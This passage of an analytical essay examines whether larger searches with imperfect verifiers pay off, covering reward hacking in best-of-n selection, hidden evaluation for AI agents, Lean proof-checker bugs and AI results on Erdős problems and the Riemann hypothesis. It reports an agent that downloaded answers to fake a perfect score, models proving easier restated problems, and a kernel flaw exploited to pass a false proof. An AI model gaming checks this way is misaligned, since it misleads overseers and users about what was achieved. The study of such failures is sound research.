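Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the answers from Brown's repeated-sampling experiment, using 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Six reward models, which are trained to score answers, scored every answer.

On three sets of answers, all six reward models gave correct answers a higher average score than wrong ones. For five of the six, the scores of wrong answers varied more. On individual problems, about 71% of cases met both conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall.

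Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising up to 8,192 candidates. The table gives the results for four of the reward models, first on all problems and then only on those where reward hacking occurred:

| Reward model | All problems, 32 candidates | All problems, 8,192 | Reward-hacking problems, 32 | Reward-hacking problems, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
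| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Searching 256 times as much added between three and six percentage points overall. The fall in the last column is partly a selection effect, because the researchers chose those problems for showing reward hacking, but it is still strikingly large. On problems like these, a user would have got much better results by stopping at 32.

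The average can keep rising because the crossover varies enormously. On grade-school problems, the Allen Institute's model scored correct answers 1.3 points higher on average than incorrect ones, and the SDs differed by about 0.5, so the formula gives a crossover of roughly 20 candidates. For the largest Skywork model in the table, on harder problems answered by Pythia-12B, the gap was 4.4 points and the SDs differed by only about 0.1, so the crossover is far beyond the number of candidates any search could produce. These estimates are rough because the figures pool many problems and the real scores aren't exactly normal.

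Even where a correct answer eventually gets the top score as the number of attempts, n, grows, the improvement is slow. If the scores follow normal distributions, the chance of failing on a problem falls only roughly as a power of n, whereas with a perfect verifier it falls exponentially.

One remedy is to stop searching sooner. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores, assume the curve with the higher average represents correct answers, and stop once the search passes the estimated crossover. With the largest Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 candidates, this cut computation by 28% without changing overall accuracy much. On the reward-hacking problems, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, well below the 15.7% reached with 32 candidates.

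Halder and Pehlevan reach a similar conclusion from a different model. More samples keep reducing the error if the judge's scores are close enough to the truth, but if the scores are far off, there is a best number of samples, beyond which the error grows. They found such a number when small language models answered school mathematics questions and another model judged the answers.

### Why the winner of a large search is overrated

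A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the verifier overrates it. Choosing the highest score favours candidates for which both are true, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests.

Suppose that candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and that the verifier adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The top score among 1,000 candidates is then about 4.6 on average, but the winner's true quality is only 2.3. With a million candidates, the top score is 6.9 and the winner's true quality is 3.4. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the winning score also overstates true quality by more, about 3.4 instead of 2.3. Judging progress by the winning score therefore makes the improvement look twice as large as it is.

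The same thing happens with robots. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and finds that larger searches increasingly pick candidates whose predicted scores are too high. Choosing partly at random among the high scorers helped only modestly. Too much randomness wasted the information in the scores, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

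A fresh evaluation of the winner removes the exaggeration, and better evaluation during the search can improve the winner itself. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AIRA2* with AI agents that competed in 30 past data-science contests. Usually, each agent chooses how to split the data for testing and reports its own score. A lucky split can then make a poor solution look good, and the search builds on it. The team also saw a bug in an agent's evaluation code produce perfect scores, which stopped further progress because no later solution could beat them.

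Their alternative is to split the data once and use the same split for every candidate. The agents are given 80% of the data. A separate program scores their solutions on another 10%, whose answers are hidden from them, and uses the last 10% only to choose the final winner. With this hidden evaluation, the system's average percentile rank against the human entrants rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. Without it, the rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. The rise from 71.8 to 76.0 is only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty in each figure, but the 20-point gap between the two setups at 72 hours is much larger than that uncertainty.

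Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame this kind of stagnation on noisy evaluation, whereas earlier researchers had blamed overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its test data. Choosing the winner using the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as using unseen data, which would be surprising if the agents had been overfitting. They caution that this could change with more compute.

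Hidden evaluation doesn't help if the agent can get the answers elsewhere. On a different benchmark of 20 research tasks, the system beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit of the code raised concerns about five of them. In one, the agent had downloaded the correct answers from the internet and built a lookup table from them, which earned a perfect score.

### What a proof checker guarantees

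Formal proof avoids most of these problems. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. If the kernel works correctly, f in the formula above is zero, so more search doesn't raise the rate of false proofs. A success rate of one in a million can therefore be useful in mathematics and almost worthless in a field where the verifier passes one wrong answer in 1,000.

Like any software, the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that let malicious code get a false theorem accepted (Lean, 2026). Lean needed another fix six days later. According to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, this second flaw had allowed an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, to pass. Such flaws matter more in a large search, because exploiting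 one may be the only way to pass when a statement is false or extremely hard to prove.

The main protection is to check a proof with several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This makes a false proof much less likely to pass, but one still could, since each kernel may have bugs of its own.

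A more ordinary risk is a valid proof of the wrong statement. Derek Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may rewrite a problem as an easier one and prove that instead. Even if the model can't change the statement, the person who wrote it may have made a mistake. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formal statements are accidentally easy, and that a system proves all of those and 1% of the rest. About two-thirds of its accepted proofs are then worthless, although Lean checked every one correctly. That share grows as real successes become rarer.

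People can reduce this risk by agreeing on the statement before the search begins. Lean's public benchmark does this by having reviewers examine each new problem, and software then checks the solutions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis over a year before anyone claimed a Lean proof of it. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か 167年来の超難問、数学史を揺るがす可能性* reports that when that claim came in November 2026, two independent tools confirmed that the proof matched the standard definition in Lean's mathematical library. Reviewers then had to read only a short statement and its definitions to know what the system had proved.

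### Tasks without a cheap, exact check

Few tasks outside mathematics have a verifier like Lean. Programs come with tests, but the tests may miss errors. A proposed drug needs a trial, and a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. In these fields, a better generator or a larger search budget can produce more of the rare successes without anyone being able to pick them out and use them. The steep view must therefore also assume there that the verifier is strict enough to identify successes this rare.

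An expensive exact check can still be useful if something else narrows the field first. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 works and each laboratory test costs $1,000. Testing at random costs about $10 million per success. If a learned score can discard 99% of the failures without losing the successes, the cost falls to about $100,000, even if the score can't identify which of the remaining candidates works.

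Those who expect steep returns can also reply that learned verifiers will improve along with the models. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and a small improvement in the verifier can matter as much as one in the generator. Suppose one answer in a million is correct, and the scores of correct and wrong answers have the same spread. If correct answers score 1 standard deviation higher on average, the search needs more than 10⁴⁵ candidates before the top-scored answer is as likely to be right as wrong. If they score 5 standard deviations higher, it needs about 1.5 million.

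The Skywork results give this reply some support. The 8-billion-parameter verifier was less than one percentage point more accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter one with 32 candidates, and about two points more accurate with 8,192. Its advantage grew with the size of the search, as the argument predicts, but remained small for a model nearly five times as large. A gain on average problems may also be a poor guide to rare successes. A better test would look separately at problems where correct answers are in the minority, as *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) does when it compares a learned verifier with majority voting.

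Combining verifiers could help more. Two verifiers that each pass 1% of wrong answers would together pass 1 in 10,000, provided their mistakes are independent. But models often make the same mistakes, and the wrong answers that rank highest in a large search are the ones most likely to pass both. Developers also need examples of correct answers to train a verifier and measure its errors, and they have none for a problem that nobody has solved.

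## The record in elite mathematics, and whether it carries over

In July 2025 the best AI systems could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sixteen months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. This would strongly support the steep view only if results on the hardest problems improved much faster than the systems' general strength.

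The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (166 in another edition of Epoch's table). That is about 16 points a year, close to the pace since 2024. By this measure, the pace of general progress stayed roughly steady while the mathematical results became far more impressive.

A steady rise can still be large. If five points on the index still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, 17 points correspond to tasks about ten times as long. The mathematics of 2026 therefore followed a large general improvement, and we can't infer from it what a small one would do.

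The index is also an imperfect measure of optimisation strength. It combines scores on many ordinary tests, so it doesn't measure how much a laboratory spends on searching for one proof. Epoch can't score models it has no access to, such as the unreleased model that produced OpenAI's October proofs. If developers trained their models especially hard on mathematics, mathematical results would also improve faster than the index, even if gains in general strength didn't bring steep returns.

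These are the main results, with what is known about how people and machines produced and checked them:

| Date | Result | System | Budget and human role | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five of six olympiad problems | Experimental models from Google and OpenAI | One submission per problem | Human graders |
| July 2025 to September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to 97.6% | Successive models, most recently GPT-6 Astra | Mostly Epoch AI's standard setup | Known answers |
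| 20 May 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI model | Human role unclear | 18-page proof, later a Lean version |
| 19 July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | Alpöge ran the model on a problem that a colleague suggested | Independent mathematicians |
| By August 2026 | 9 of 353 formal statements about Erdős problems | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus | Automated proof search | Lean |
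| 1 September 2026 | 2 of 68 selected Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | $300 per conjecture, no human help | Lean |
| 8 September 2026 | Forced Navier–Stokes problem | Unreleased OpenAI system | Reportedly $15 million and 10,000 AI systems; dispute over human ideas | Lean |
| 6 October 2026 | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased OpenAI model | Outside OpenAI's usual single-prompt procedure | Mathematicians are studying the proof |
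| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Claude | About six weeks with Alpöge, who chose the approach | Lean and several independent checkers |

### Olympiad gold and FrontierMath

The olympiad result is the weakest evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and its AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 the year before. Because the exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, a slightly improved system and a much improved one would have got the same score.

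Reliability did improve. The models needed five complete proofs for a gold medal and had one submission for each, so a modest gain on single problems can make a rare medal likely. A model that solves each problem 60% of the time solves all five 8% of the time, while one that solves each 90% of the time solves all five 59% of the time.

A larger search budget could have achieved much of the same result. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests, had publicly available models write 32 solutions to a problem and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. The organisers said this raised performance significantly. With four entries per problem, each chosen this way, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and came fairly close on two others.

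How rarely people solve a problem may also differ from how rarely models do. On MathArena, no public model solved the problem that was easiest of the six for people. A person can see that removing a line along the side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle. The experimental models eventually reached the same conclusion, but through paragraphs of algebra.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a better measure of change. It is a set of research-level problems with known answers that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. The best score was about 5% at its release in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems (13%) in one run and eight across two runs. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath’s toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 reached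 about 75% and Fable 5 88%. Astra scored 97.6% in September.

During this period, in June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the test's 50 original problems and removed seven (systems-analysis.ru). That could have raised scores without any change in the models, but not by nearly enough to explain the rise. Even if all 19 flawed problems had been impossible to get right, GPT-5 Pro's six solutions would have come from at least 29 sound problems, a score of at most 21%.

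OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. That is a reason for some caution about its own models' scores, but it doesn't explain the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.

The rise in Tier 4 scores is real, but it isn't clearly steeper than ordinary progress would produce. If scores on a typical benchmark follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve, and a tenfold increase in effective compute takes a model from 10% to 90%, then going from 5% to 97.6% takes about 33 times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would take 18 months, and the actual rise took 14.

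On the rest of FrontierMath, a better model seems to matter more than a larger budget. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* concluded from 32 runs of GPT-5 that 100 more would not uncover many new solutions. It then pooled more than 120 runs by many models and estimated that even the share of problems solved by at least one of them would level off below 70%. Fable 5 later scored 87% on the three easier tiers.

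But Epoch later corrected 123 of the 300 problems in those tiers and removed five more. If 43% of the problems were flawed, the test itself may partly explain the ceiling, because more attempts don't help when the answer key is wrong. Rerunning GPT-5 many times on the corrected problems would show how much of the ceiling remains.

### Solutions to open problems

Counting how many open problems a system has solved can be difficult. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, resolved nine of the 353 formal statements it tried, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements cover only seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth is resolved depends on what Erdős meant by "density", a sixth still has an unresolved part, and the system resolved only a variant of the seventh.

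Four clear solutions still have value, but they don't show how the system compares with an earlier one. The list also included whatever questions volunteers happened to formalise, from famous to obscure.

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written numerous papers on it before an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Bloom, who had criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark, called this and two other AI solutions a watershed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. An existence proof needs only one example, so it doesn't show how often AI succeeds.

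The Jacobian conjecture is about when a transformation given by polynomials can be reversed. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find an explicit counterexample in three dimensions. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians have verified it. Explicit counterexamples are ideal targets for search because they can be extremely hard to find but take only a short calculation to check. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no such object to search for.

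The Navier–Stokes result shows how hard it can be to separate the model's contribution from everything else. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In the forced version, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution and released a formal proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that, hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, building on a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

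According to Willison, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked with both Claude and OpenAI's models for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They then learned that an OpenAI team was using a similar approach, and Buckmaster publicly complained about the company's conduct. The origin of the approach matters for the steep view because, if people had already identified the forced problem as the promising route, they had done part of the search before the model started.

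ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* puts OpenAI's reported spending at $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. That would pay for 50,000 attempts at $300 each. If the attempts were independent, a system that succeeded once in 50,000 tries on average would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The result is remarkable mathematics, but a large budget and a good human idea could account for much of it without a large recent gain in the model.

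According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November. Few people paid attention because Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős is the clearest test in the record because it avoids most of these uncertainties. Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures within the $300 limit and three more at higher cost, while the other four models resolved none.

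The five problems differ substantially from one another. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. The powers of two work, with a largest member of 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on this by more than a fixed factor, but Astra proved that, for any fixed factor, some set improves on it by more.

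Problem 126, on the primes that divide sums, is also about whole numbers. The other three concern graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges:

- Problem 74 starts from an infinite graph whose finite parts are all almost two-colourable, meaning that after the removal of a few edges, two colours are enough to give joined points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three are enough if the number of removed edges grows slowly enough.
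- Problem 548 says that a graph with enough edges must contain every tree (a connected graph without loops) of a given size.
- Problem 571 concerns the most edges a graph can have while avoiding a given pattern. Astra proved that this number can grow like n raised to any fractional power from 1 up to 2, if one chooses the pattern suitably.

The costs say more about search than the total of five does:

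| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solved the first two problems every time, so extra attempts added nothing there. On the other three, every success cost more than $300, so those runs would have failed under the official limit. The additional solutions therefore seem to have come from longer attempts as well as more attempts.

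For the 56 conjectures that Astra tried repeatedly and never solved, 172 failures in a row suggest an average success rate below about 1.7%. If so, another 172 attempts would produce at most three solutions on average, and would cost about $95,000 at $550 each, roughly the cost of the failed official attempts. A few conjectures were easy for Astra, a few were difficult, and the great majority were beyond any budget Epoch tried. We should expect diminishing returns to search from such a mixture.

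Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. This variety makes it less likely that Astra had hit on one lucky idea. It also suggests that mathematicians had missed several ways to settle each problem.

It is hard to tell from the scores how far the other models are behind Astra. Astra's solutions cost $159 on average for problem 74 and $211 for problem 126. A model that needed four times as much would usually have run out of money at $300 and scored zero, and so would a model that needed a thousand times as much. The steep view predicts the larger ratio, but Epoch gave the other models only one attempt at each problem.

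A fairly cheap way to tell these possibilities apart would be to give GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 ten attempts each at problems 74 and 126, with limits of several thousand dollars. If they succeeded at $1,000, the better generator's advantage would be equivalent to only a few times as much search. If they failed every attempt, its advantage on these problems would be much larger than the general scores suggest.

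Better tools don't seem to explain the difference. Epoch let all the models use its store of papers and delegate work to copies of themselves. On OEIS Open, a similar test with 492 conjectures about number sequences, neither tool improved accuracy over a basic agent.

Adamczewski and Bloom list 17 conjectures as solved by late October, a large increase over Astra's five in less than two months. But many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release rather than the $300 test, so the increase could be due to a better model or a larger budget.

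### From a failed attempt to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros are easy to find and unimportant. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of one half.

In August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the attempt produced a new partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic published. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. Alpöge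 and Claude had a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis by 16 November.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's library of established mathematics) certified that the theorem's statement and its proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the communities' announcement, which the organisation that develops Lean endorsed. The reviewers ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid argument. Andrew Sutherland at MIT also documented a rebuild of the whole project on an isolated machine, which reproduced the exported proof byte for byte.

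The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so the delay is procedural and gives no reason to doubt the proof.

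Of the usual reasons to discount a result like this, selective reporting is the least serious here, because people had named the problem in advance. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that until this result, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. He adds that a week earlier, forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035.

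Anthropic had a commercial reason to want good news, since it had gone public the day before. But anyone can download the proof and check it without having to trust the company.

Human help calls for a much larger correction. Alpöge writes in his note that he had been combining two ideas, one of which was already new, in a simplified setting, and then found the right full-scale problem to apply them to. He says Claude took over from there and "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also suggested how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts, a suggestion he expected to astonish other mathematicians. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he hasn't fully mastered some of the mathematics in the proof.

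So Claude did much more than write up a human argument. But a specialist chose the direction, and that choice may have ruled out an enormous number of dead ends. Alpöge says his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages, which also suggests a very large search. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that he has published no procedure that an ordinary user of Claude could repeat.

People also worked less hard on the problem than its 167 years open would suggest. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) described it as a million-dollar problem that hardly anyone was trying to solve. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof of over 900 pages without AI, but he said it was far from ready. A focused effort by a specialist and a powerful model may therefore have had little recent human competition.

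At 16 points a year, Epoch's index would rise about four points between Claude's failure in August and the proof in November. The steep view predicts that a small general improvement like this can lead to a historic result. But the August attempt began with a request to the model, whereas in the autumn an expert worked with Claude for about six weeks. The amount of search may also have differed, and any of these changes could explain the new result.

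Mathematicians have commented more on the size of the achievement than on its cause. Before the certification, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, 2026) that the proof would clearly be a historic milestone if it fully checked out. Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, had been shocked by OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof and found this one "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

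Keating's comments on the quasi-Riemann proof are more useful for judging what kind of search succeeded. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), he says the proof used many things that people had toyed with but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Small gains per step could multiply when the task is to find a long combination of familiar ideas. Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof works quite differently.

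In March, months before the proof, Terence Tao said that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It is still uncertain whether this proof contains either. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought the proof was extremely likely to be correct, but said no human understood it yet.

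### Whether mathematics is a special case

A mathematical search can fail a million times without harming anyone, needs no laboratory, and ends with a proof that a computer can check. Few other kinds of work have all these advantages, so results in mathematics may be weak evidence about other fields. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

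Even in mathematics, checking a proof written in ordinary prose takes a lot of work. In the second round of First Proof, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 prose solutions, with two or three referees for each. Checking became easy only once somebody had translated an argument into Lean, and until recently that translation could take longer than finding the argument. AI systems now do much of the translation themselves. Mathematics may therefore be the first field where models got good enough to write their work in a checkable form, rather than an exception.

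Software is the most obvious next candidate. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that programs work as intended. A programmer can state precisely what a sorting routine or an encryption library should do, but it's much harder to state formally that a program is pleasant to use or that a medicine is safe.

Experiments impose a different limit, because they take time however clever the system is. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds, each with one day of thinking and six days in the laboratory. Thinking ten times as fast would shorten it from 140 days to 122, whereas a mathematical project with 20 days of thinking and no experiments would shrink to two days. Scientists would gain most from a system that chooses better experiments. If it needed ten rounds instead of 20, the project would take 70 days even if the system thought no faster.

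Parts of mathematics also lack an easy check. Litt has written that in his own research, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them, and Lean can't check whether a lemma is worth stating. Small gains in search power could therefore greatly improve a system's results on questions that other people pose, but improve its research as a whole much less.

There is also some direct evidence that an exact test isn't enough. The NanoGPT speedrun has a clear measure of success and takes only minutes per run, yet GPT-5.5 gained only about a quarter of what METR would expect people to gain for the same money. The same model scores about 75% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a score few mathematicians could match outside their own fields. Yudkowsky's forecast may still come true for later models, but GPT-5.5's skill in mathematics did not carry over to this highly testable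 piece of AI research.

Computer security is another comparison, because attacks have many steps and a computer can confirm whether each one worked. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Testers can measure either the average number of steps a model completes or the share of runs that reach the end. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's chance of completing each step rises from 95% to 98%, and that a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed would rise by about half, from 15 to 23, while the share of complete runs would nearly triple, from 19% to 52%.

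Which score matters depends on the attacker's aim. Half a proof may be worthless, but an intruder who gets halfway may already have found something valuable. Failure is also riskier outside a simulation. A laboratory can discard 999 failed proofs and keep the one that Lean accepts, but an attacker who fails repeatedly on a real network may alert the defenders, who can then block the way in.
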